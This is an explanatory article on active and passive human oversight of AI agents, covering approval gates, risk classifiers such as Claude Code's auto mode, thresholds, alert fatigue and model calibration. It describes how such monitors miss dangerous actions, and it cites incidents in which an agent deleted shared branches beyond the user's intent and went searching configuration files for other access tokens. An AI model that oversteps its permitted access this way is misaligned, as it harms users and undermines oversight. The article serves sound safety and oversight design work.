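# Active and passive human supervision of AI systems: confidence thresholds and alert fatigue

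## Active supervision, passive supervision and confidence thresholds

Human supervision of an AI system, or human oversight, means having people watch what the system does and step in to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge it by whether harms become less likely or less severe. By that standard, an organisation can appoint an overseer and provide a screen and a stop button, but still have no effective oversight.

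People supervise AI systems in two main ways. Under active supervision, the system cannot proceed until a person acts, for example by approving, editing or choosing. Under passive supervision, the system proceeds while a person watches or waits for alerts and can intervene. An alert is any signal for a person to look at a case. Few people have time to look at every case, so many systems compute a score for each one and send a person only the cases beyond a threshold. A cautious threshold sends the reviewer more of the dangerous cases but also many more harmless ones, and a reviewer who receives too many harmless cases stops examining them.

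### One agent under both arrangements

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The AI company Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on its users' computers. Suppose an engineer asks it to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a codebase where programmers try out changes. The agent lists the branches on the company's shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and prepares a command to delete them. The engineer may have meant only the copies on her own laptop. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, adapts this case from Anthropic's internal incident log.

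Under active supervision, the agent stops before each command and shows an approval prompt, which holds the system until a person allows or refuses that action. The engineer allows the listing. When the deletion comes up, she has to notice that it reaches the shared server and refuse it. Preventing the deletion depends on her reading that one prompt correctly, and she may have approved dozens of harmless ones before it. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

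Claude Code's auto mode moves most of the work to passive supervision. The agent reads files and edits those inside the project without any check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go first to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each one. A fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block too much, checks each action first, and slower reasoning then reviews whatever it flags. The classifier is meant to block the deletion of the shared branches, because the request was vague and the action irreversible. The agent then receives the reason for the refusal and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the engineer. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

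Anthropic adjusts auto mode's cut-off through wording rather than a number, by instructing the fast filter to err on the side of blocking. A count of blocks then determines when a person hears about the problem. Other systems compare an explicit score with a numeric threshold. Both approaches set how suspicious a case must look before it requires a person's attention.

Systems also differ in what happens when a case crosses the threshold. If the agent pauses for an answer, that command is under active supervision even though the rest of the session is not. If the agent informs the engineer only after running an irreversible command, she has been notified but has no control over it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws this distinction between notification and control. Many real systems mix active and passive supervision, and the labels fit single decisions better than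 whole products.

### Older names, and a dispute over "active"

Most writing on the subject uses the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the human had to prevent unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorised consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human gave feedback that a model could learn from. A user who approves an agent's commands now does all three jobs at once.

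*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop, like a gate, if the process can produce no output without their contribution. A person is on the loop, like a switch, if the process produces output by default and they can prevent or change it. This boundary falls between levels 5 and 6 of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, although the scale doesn't mark it. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion only if the person approves, so an agent stops when the engineer is away. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion, so the agent proceeds if the engineer doesn't respond.

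Active supervision corresponds to the gate and passive supervision to the switch. By the early 1990s, researchers studying cockpit automation called these management by consent and management by exception. In management by consent, the automation works towards goals the pilot has set but needs the pilot's agreement before each new phase of flight or critical procedure. The Airbus A320, for instance, would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until the pilot enabled it. In management by exception, the automation does everything unless the pilot objects. Researchers were already worried that pilots' consent would become perfunctory.

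Management by exception is older than computers. In 1999 Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, traced it to the management theory of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when Frederick Taylor advised that an assistant should go through all reports and point out only the unusually good and bad results to the manager. From the 1970s engineers gave the assistant's job to a computer. Dekker and Woods put working air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only exceptions. The controllers had too little evidence to justify taking control back early, but if they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a deteriorating situation. Letting a computer decide when to involve them did not solve the problem, because a computer using a fixed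 threshold typically alerted them too early or too late.

Dekker and Woods also distinguish an anomaly, in which the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, in which whoever is managing the process handles it badly. The distinction also applies to agents. A failed login is an anomaly, and a good agent will often deal with it. It is an exception if the agent reacts by searching configuration files for other access tokens, possibly meant for a different task, as one did in Anthropic's log. A threshold on error messages would trigger an alert in both cases, and the engineer could learn little from the alert about which one she faces.

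None of these terms has a settled meaning. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) applies "human in the loop" to systems in which the agent makes routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases, though Baum and Laux would describe much of this as "on the loop". The meaning of "active" is also disputed. Verdantix's *Active Vs. Passive Human-In-The-Loop* (April 2026), by the analyst Aleksander Milligan, reserves the word for people who materially shape the output by editing it, writing down a rationale, checking evidence or choosing between alternatives, and excludes those who only clear approval gates. But its list of "active" products includes Zapier, a workflow tool whose pause points can be simple approval requests.

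The stricter usage has merit, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise holds that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become, and treat the quality of the person's attention as a separate matter. Their usage is better for weighing evidence, because whether active supervision keeps people attentive is still an open question, and defining "active" as "attentive" would settle it by definition.

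### Low confidence and high risk

A system can use a confidence score or a risk score to determine when to involve a person. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, and the system asks for help when the score falls below a threshold. A risk score estimates how likely a case is to cause harm or how serious that harm would be, and the system issues a warning when the score exceeds a threshold.

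An agent's confidence often doesn't match the harm a mistake would do. An agent may be 99% sure which branches are old and still be about to delete a colleague's work. It may also have no idea whether the user wants a grey button or a blue one, when a wrong guess would take a few seconds to fix. A confidence threshold would interrupt the engineer about the button and allow the deletion. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask for clarification when it has low confidence in its reading of the user's intent, and separately that it always need approval for irreversible actions such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, however confident it is.

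A confidence score comes from the supervised system itself, so whatever misled the system about the task may also have misled it about its own reliability. A risk score can come from a separate model. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot sway the result with a persuasive justification. This does not make the classifier reliable. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then treated something the user had said earlier as consent.

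Some systems use a two-threshold policy, which handles cases with low and high scores automatically and sends those in between to a person. A company might let commands with a risk score under 0.1 run, block those over 0.9 and show an engineer only the rest.

A confidence threshold depends on calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated agent gives a hundred answers at 90% confidence, about ninety should be right. If only seventy are, a company that accepts them all without review lets in thirty errors instead of the ten it expected.

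### False alarms, base rates and inattention

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alert on a harmless case, such as a command that deletes a temporary file. A miss is a harmful case that raises no alert, such as the deletion of the shared branches. Moving a threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Anthropic's fast filter, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage lowered the first figure to 0.4% but raised the second to 17%.

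A reviewer's experience of these rates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are dangerous before any screening. If ten commands in 10,000 would do harm, the base rate is 0.1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real. If an engineer gets fifty alerts and ten concern real dangers, precision is 20%. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to 10,000 commands, using invented base rates and assuming that every blocked command goes to a person.

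| Check | Dangerous commands | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 10 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| Both stages | 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

With ten dangerous commands, five out of six alerts are false even if the check wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. A much larger share of the same check's alerts would be correct if dangerous commands were common. The fast filter catches one more dangerous command, but the engineer has to read about 800 more false alarms. The miss rate is less certain than the false-positive rate because Anthropic measured it on only 52 real dangerous actions, and a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

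The table is based on the assumption that the engineer examines every alert with equal care. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response as people receive many alerts, most of them unimportant. For example, after closing forty harmless warnings, a security analyst closes the next one without reading it. Under active supervision, the same decline is called approval fatigue, and people allow requests without examining them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. An engineer who assumes that a deletion is safe because no warning appeared shows automation bias, even if she has not seen an alert all week.

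Fatigue and automation bias can look identical in the records, since both may lead a reviewer to click "approve" quickly, but they need different remedies. Sending fewer alerts should help a tired reviewer, but it also gives a trusting one more chances to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.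 Baum and Laux read this as on-the-loop oversight in which the person must also be truly able to intervene. The article does create one gate, requiring two competent people to each confirm an identification by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it, with possible exemptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. It does not limit how many alerts one person may have to handle. The article's duties do not apply yet. After a postponement in 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) lists medical devices, toys and lifts among these products.

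### Which evidence can answer which question

Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate where a threshold should sit if the reviewer is reliable, and how it should change if every extra alert makes the reviewer perform worse, but not to find out how quickly real people tire. They can measure that in laboratory experiments on alarms and long periods of monitoring, because they control how often alerts come and how many are false, though the participants are seldom doing their own jobs.

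Usage records and surveys from coding agents cover many people doing real work. They show how often users approve requests, but a high approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those requests users should have refused. Experiments in which researchers plant a dangerous action among an agent's requests provide that number, but in an artificial setting.

Hospitals and security teams have years of alert records, which can show how many alerts people receive and how many they override or ignore. Field studies of breast cancer screening come closest to measuring the outcome that matters, since they can compare how many cancers clinics find when an AI threshold is used to determine which scans people read and how closely, and when it isn't. Accident investigations reconstruct single failures in detail, including what the person on watch saw and when. They can establish that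 a type of failure happens, but not how often.

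## How a threshold is chosen when the reviewer is reliable

The standard theory of thresholds assumes that the reviewer judges every referred case correctly, however many there are. A dangerous case then causes harm only if the system fails to refer it. Real reviewers become less accurate as their load grows, so the theory describes the best result a threshold could achieve.

### One classifier at two settings

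Suppose a company's AI agents take 10,000 actions in a week and 20 of them are dangerous, a base rate of 0.2%. A classifier gives each action a risk score, and an engineer reads every action that scores above the threshold. At a low threshold, the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous actions and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The engineer gets 19 real alerts and 998 false alarms, so about 2% of the 1,017 actions she reads are dangerous. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 80% of the dangerous actions and flags 1% of the harmless ones. She reads about 116 actions, and 16 of them (about 14%) are dangerous. Both percentages are low because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1.

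Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches three more dangerous actions and adds about 900 reviews, or about 300 for each additional action caught. The company can't judge from precision whether the extra reviews are worthwhile. It has to compare the effort of 300 reviews with the harm of letting one dangerous action go ahead.

### The cost rule

Take a single action that has probability p of doing harm. If the engineer reviews it, the company pays for the review and nothing else, because she is reliable. If the action runs without review, the company usually pays nothing, but with probability p it pays the cost of a miss. The expected cost of skipping the review is therefore p times the cost of a miss. A review is worthwhile when

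p × cost of a miss > cost of a review,

or, after dividing both sides by the cost of a miss,

p > cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss.

If a review counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 500, the threshold is a 1/500, or 0.2%, chance of harm. The engineer should see an action even when it is 99.7% likely to be harmless. The table applies these values to the week's 10,000 actions.

| Policy | Reviews | Dangerous actions missed | Precision | Total cost |
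|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 20 | – | 10,000 |
| High threshold | 116 | 4 | 14% | 2,116 |
| Low threshold | 1,017 | 1 | 2% | 1,517 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 0 | 0.2% | 10,000 |

The low threshold has the lower total cost even though 98% of its alerts are false. If a miss cost only as much as 100 reviews, the high threshold would have the lower total, at 516 against 1,117. The totals are equal when a miss costs as much as about 300 reviews. Reviewing everything costs the same as reviewing nothing because the base rate happens to equal the cost threshold, so reviewing an average action saves only as much as the review costs. All of the savings therefore come from the classifier's ability to sort the actions.

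The main difficulty in practice is estimating the cost of a miss. The threshold is inversely proportional to that cost, so if a miss costs 5,000 instead of 500, the threshold drops from 0.2% to 0.02%. Wrongly deleting a test file may waste a few minutes, while wrongly deleting a customer database may put a company out of business, so a single threshold for every kind of action will be too strict for some and too lax for others. A system can set a separate threshold for each kind of action, or multiply the probability of harm by its likely cost and compare the result with the cost of a review.

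### Signal detection theory

Psychologists reach the same rule through signal detection theory, which describes how an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. Dangerous cases tend to give the observer more evidence of danger than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly. The observer reports a danger whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold, called a criterion in the theory.

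*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. The best criterion depends on how often it rains, how good or bad each outcome is, and how similar rainy and dry mornings look. If it rains on half of all days and both mistakes are equally bad, the commuter should drive whenever the chance of rain is at least 50%. If her eyesight and the skies stay the same, she can get caught in the rain less often only by driving on more dry days. Similarly, the company would need a better classifier to reduce both misses and false alarms.

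The expected-value formula that Lynn and colleagues use also shows how strong the evidence has to be. The company should refer an action when its score is at least k times as common among dangerous actions as among harmless ones, where

k = (harmless actions per dangerous action) × (cost of a needless review) ÷ (saving from catching a danger).

In the example, there are 499 harmless actions for each dangerous one. A needless review counts as a loss of 1 and a missed danger as a loss of 500, so catching a danger saves 499 after subtracting the review. These values make k equal to 1, so the engineer should see any action whose score is more typical of dangerous actions than of harmless ones. Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 15% of the dangerous actions and 9% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 1.7. Because this ratio is greater than 1, the low threshold is better than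 the high one.

If dangerous actions were ten times rarer, k would be about 10, and the same move would lose money. Two companies could run the same classifier and assign the same cost to a miss, yet need different thresholds because their agents do different work. Lynn and colleagues note that participants in experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs, which is a good reason to calculate the threshold rather than set it by feel.

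The choice of classifier involves the same trade-off. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu compares the models by a cost equal to the false-alarm rate times the share of benign content, plus the miss rate times the share of harmful content times the relative cost of a miss. When harmful content is rare and a miss costs no more than a false alarm, OLMo has the lowest cost because it seldom raises an alarm. With the company's figures, where 0.2% of content is harmful and a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, Qwen's cost would be less than half of OLMo's.

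### Chow's rule and the two-threshold policy

The equivalent result in computer science is Chow's rule, which determines when a classifier should decline to decide. Chow set out the trade-off between errors and refusals in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives a modern statement. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the classifier should decline whenever the probability that its best answer is correct is 1 − c or less. For example, if the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. The 2020 paper assumes that c is below one half. With two possible answers, the likelier one is wrong at most half the time, so declining at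 a higher penalty would never be better than answering.

For a yes-or-no question such as "is this action dangerous?", Chow's rule gives two thresholds, c and 1 − c. The lower threshold is the same as the cost rule's, because c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error.

Chow's rule in this form treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is rarely true of an agent's actions, so the upper cut-off needs its own calculation. An automatic block is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Suppose a needless block costs the company as much as ten reviews, because the agent abandons useful work. Automatic blocking is then cheaper than a review when 10 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which happens when p is above 90%. The company should allow actions with p below 0.2%, block those above 90% and send the rest to the engineer.

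In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Murić and Minton (2026) test how well such a policy works when people can review only some of the cases. They assume a perfect reviewer and perfectly calibrated scores. They simulate 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores near 0 or 1 and few in the middle, and try 900 pairs of thresholds. They measure results by F1, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found and equals 1 when both are perfect. If people review 20% of the cases, the best pair of thresholds gives an F1 of about 0.93. Each further increase in review raises F1 by less, because the most doubtful cases have already gone to a person.

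The shape of that curve is more useful than the 20% figure, which doesn't carry over to agents because about half of the simulated cases are positive, whereas one in 500 of the company's actions is dangerous. The paper's formal objective is also flawed because it counts only true positives, so a system could maximise it by accepting every case without review. The F1 results avoid this problem because F1 also penalises false positives.

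Murić and Minton also ask which cases a person should see first when review is scarce. If both errors are equally harmful, review is most valuable at a score of 50%, where the system is most likely to be wrong. The answer changes when a miss is much worse than a needless block. If a miss has a loss of 500 and a needless block has a loss of 10, an action with probability p of being harmful has an expected loss of 500p if the system allows it and 10 × (1 − p) if the system blocks it. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at a probability of about 2%. The engineer's time is therefore best spent on actions that are about 98% likely to be harmless. She can leave actions near 50% to the automatic block, because a needless block does much less harm than a miss.

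The rule only requires the system to place each case on the correct side of each cut-off. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, if the upper cut-off is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. They therefore train a separate classifier for each cut-off, without estimating probabilities. In systems that do estimate probabilities, errors matter most near the cut-offs.

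### When review time sets the threshold

Many organisations start from the number of reviews their staff can do. If the engineer has four hours a week and spends two minutes on each action, she can review 120 actions. The company ranks the week's actions by risk and sends her the top 120, which puts the threshold close to the high setting in the example. The low setting would take her 34 hours a week. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a formal version called bounded abstention, which minimises errors, weighted by severity, while limiting the share of cases referred.

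A fixed review capacity still implies a judgment about how much preventing harm is worth. By stopping at the high threshold, the company acts as if preventing a miss were worth less than about 300 reviews. If it believes the true figure is 500, it should find the extra 30 hours for another 900 reviews, because they would prevent three misses, worth 1,500 reviews in total. Budget holders seldom see the decision this way, because a staffing plan doesn't list the dangerous actions that nobody reads.

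Because the engineer's time is limited, the threshold also depends on the volume of work. If the agents' output doubles and the engineer's hours don't, the company has to raise the threshold and accept a higher miss rate, even though no individual action has become safer. A threshold that always refers the top 120 actions fills the engineer's list with harmless ones in a quiet week, and can leave out dangerous ones during an attack, when there may be more than 120 of them.

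### What "90% confidence" means

The cost rule compares a probability with a ratio of costs, so it works only if the score is well calibrated. A 90% threshold on a poorly calibrated score still separates higher scores from lower ones, but it doesn't indicate how many errors get through.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An error of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

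Good calibration isn't enough, though. The score must also rank right answers above wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy, but the score can't help anyone decide which answers to check. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for one no better than chance.

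### How well calibrated language models are

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to answer questions from six sets and give the probability that each answer was right. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one task, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. In the hardest version, which allowed an error of one year, the models gave an average chance of 34%, while the true figure, computed from American life tables, was below 10%. On easy questions the models were usually underconfident. A fixed threshold on such scores therefore sends too many easy cases to people and too few hard ones.

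Calibration also varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that was then among Google's newest. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.05. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. A company that switches to a cheaper model and keeps its 90% threshold may therefore unknowingly change how many errors reach its customers.

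The work agents do is harder than answering multiple-choice questions. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. They then gave each finished patch to another agent built on the same model and asked for the probability that it was correct. The agents based on GPT-5.2 Codex gave an average of 73%, but only 35% of the patches worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. In this standard form of review, 72% of the assessments of failed patches put the probability at 70% or higher, so a company that merged every patch at or above that threshold would have merged most of the failed ones.

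The ranking was almost as poor, with a working patch scoring higher than a broken one 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. Asking before the work began gave slightly better rankings, though with only 100 tasks the difference could be chance. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45% and correctly identified the main difficulty. An agent that saw the finished patch found it plausible and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. A second opinion from another company's model would have added little, because before the work began all three models made the same prediction about a task's success 87% of the time, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

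A newer model showed the same overconfidence on harder work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that were well posed and still open, it gave itself an average chance of 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10%, which is still a remarkable result for open problems.

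Part of that gap probably comes from how the model picked the problems. Anyone who selects the tasks they feel most confident about will tend to pick ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. This matters for thresholds because a confidence threshold also selects the cases with the highest scores. The ranking in this study was fairly good, at 0.71. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the scores can help a mathematician decide what to try first but not what to expect. A supervisor could sensibly use such a score to fill a fixed number of review slots, but a rule that accepted anything rated at 75% or more would have been wrong about three times in four.

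### What recalibration can repair

If a model is consistently overconfident, an engineer can correct its scores using cases with known answers. The simplest method, temperature scaling, converts the probabilities into log-odds, divides them by a single number called the temperature, and converts the results back. Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the moderation tests were overconfident, with best-fitting temperatures from 2.7 to 9. A score of 99% becomes 85% at a temperature of 2.7 and 62% at a temperature of 9. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

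Temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged, so it can't improve the choice of cases for a reviewer with fixed capacity. Hu measured the error rate on the items left to a model when people take over the half it is least confident about. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. For OLMo-2-7B, it was still 24.7%, although OLMo had one of the lowest overall calibration errors in the study. OLMo's calibration error was also much higher on harmful items (0.31), which a moderator most needs to get right, than on benign ones (0.06).

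The same limit is clearer in the coding agents. When Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated the GPT agent's scores with Platt scaling, a similar method that fits a curve to known outcomes, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the scores still barely separated good patches from bad. An agent with almost no ability to tell them apart can be well calibrated only if it gives nearly every patch a score close to its overall success rate, which was 35% here. A company with a 90% threshold would then have to review nearly every patch, which is right for such an agent but saves no work. Telling the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, lowered the calibration error only to 0.30. For Claude and Gemini, it also appeared to improve how well the scores separated good patches from bad, though the sample was too small to be sure.

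Some classifiers give scores so close to 0 or 1 that there is hardly any room for a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two kinds of guard model, which check other models' inputs and outputs for harmful content. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. When it was limited to flagging 1% of harmless cases, it kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful ones. The other gives a score directly, and sending the half of cases it was least confident about to someone else reduced the error rate on the rest from 17.2% to 5.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier's scores suit a threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counted the wrong verdicts that guard models gave with over 90% confidence, and found comparatively high rates in Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers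 it tested.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that the model's stated confidence is almost unrelated to this signal. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually lack.

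Recalibration also depends on the base rate in the test data. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where half of the items are harmful, and it gives an action a 90% chance of harm. Among the company's actions, where the base rate is 0.2%, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%. The company's threshold of 0.2% corresponds to a score of 50%. An engineer who treated the benchmark scores as probabilities for the company's actions and set the threshold at a score of 0.2% would refer a huge number of harmless actions.

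Conformal prediction sets the threshold directly from past cases, so it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Suppose the company has a set of known dangerous actions and wants to miss no more than 5% of future ones. It sorts the known actions by risk score and sets the threshold near the lowest score. With 52 known actions, the number Anthropic had when it tested its auto mode, the threshold would be the second-lowest score. A new dangerous action is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is 2 in 53, or just under 4%. A limit of 1% would require at least 99 known actions.

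The guarantee holds only on average, and only if new dangers resemble the old ones. An attacker trying to evade the classifier will make sure they don't. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. If the classifier ranks cases badly, a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the dangers may also send most of the harmless actions to the reviewer. Hu notes that researchers have used a related method, conformal abstention, to decide when a language model should decline to answer rather than risk making something up.

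### Confident errors in a tool classifier

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows that a confidence threshold can do little when a model makes most of its errors with high confidence. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools, such as functions for sending email or deleting files. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each tool's name, description and input format and labels what the tool can do. The user sets a rule for each type of action: allow, ask or never. If the model's confidence in a label is below 0.6, the program asks the user instead of applying the rule.

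Yan tested the labels on 120 tools that three people had already classified, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model got the main type of action right for 90% of them, leaving about 12 errors. Only three tools fell below the 0.6 confidence threshold for review. Even if the model had mislabelled all three, about nine errors would still have avoided review.

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action to see how it would affect users. Without the confidence threshold, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share that could pass without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%. Even that improvement depends on the user refusing the dangerous requests, and participants in Yan's separate experiment often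 approved them.

A higher threshold would have sent more tools to the user, but it would have caught many more errors only if wrong labels tended to have lower scores than right ones. Yan found some sign of this. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels between runs. These five generally had lower confidence, though some still scored above 0.6. Labelling a tool several times and referring it to the user whenever the labels disagree would catch some of those cases, but not the tools the model mislabels the same way every time.

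## Models in which the reviewer tires

The low threshold did better in the 10,000-action example because the engineer caught every dangerous action that reached her, however many actions she had to read. Suppose instead that she stops 90% of the dangerous actions when she reads 116 actions a week, but only 20% when she reads 1,017. The high threshold sends her 16 dangerous actions, and she stops about 14. The low threshold sends her 19, and she stops about 4. Nearly three times as many dangerous actions go ahead at the low threshold, even though the classifier flags more of them.

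If a miss still costs as much as 500 reviews, the week's total cost is 2,916 at the high threshold and 9,117 at the low one. Reviewing nothing would cost 10,000, so at the low threshold the company would pay for 34 hours of reading and do only slightly better.

These catch rates are invented, but a much smaller decline would also reverse the ranking. The low threshold adds only three dangerous actions to the 16 the reviewer already sees, so she stops fewer in total than at the higher threshold once her catch rate drops below 76%. When the cost of her time is included, the low threshold has the lower total cost only if she catches more than 85% of the dangerous actions while reading nearly nine times as many alerts.

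### A higher threshold for a weaker reviewer

A review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices the danger, so the cost rule needs her catch rate as well. A review is worthwhile when

p × catch rate × cost of a miss > cost of a review,

or

p > cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × cost of a miss).

If preventing one miss is worth 500 reviews, a case is worth reviewing when its probability of being dangerous is above 0.2% for a perfect reviewer, 0.4% for one who catches half of the dangerous cases and 1% for one who catches a fifth. A weaker reviewer should therefore be shown fewer cases, because each of her reviews prevents less harm.

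This version ignores needless refusals. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) count both kinds of reviewer error. The cost of referring a case is the cost of the review plus the expected harm from the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the engineer is right 90% of the time about both dangerous and harmless actions, and a needless refusal costs as much as ten reviews. The threshold is then 0.44%, twice what it would be if her only mistakes were missed dangers.

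Yu and colleagues tested the rule on a model that uses weather and river-flow data to estimate whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. The model was right on about 93% of the days the system referred to a reviewer, so the reviewer had to do better than that to raise overall accuracy. In their simulations, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. They also weighted a missed warm day as heavily as 100 reviews. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the weighted total was equivalent to 1.6 reviews a day, even when the system allowed for the reviewer's errors. Removing the reviewer and adjusting the model's own cut-off to the weights reduced the total to 0.6.

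Both formulas use a fixed catch rate, so they understate the cost of a referral when the reviewer is tiring. Each extra alert makes her slightly worse at reviewing all the others. In the example, her catch rate falls by 70 percentage points over 901 extra alerts, or about 0.08 points per alert if the decline is linear. With 16 dangerous actions already in her queue, she misses another 0.012 of them on average for each extra alert, which costs as much as six reviews. The alert also needs its own review, so the company should count it as about seven reviews. At a 90% catch rate, this raises the threshold from 0.22% to 1.6%.

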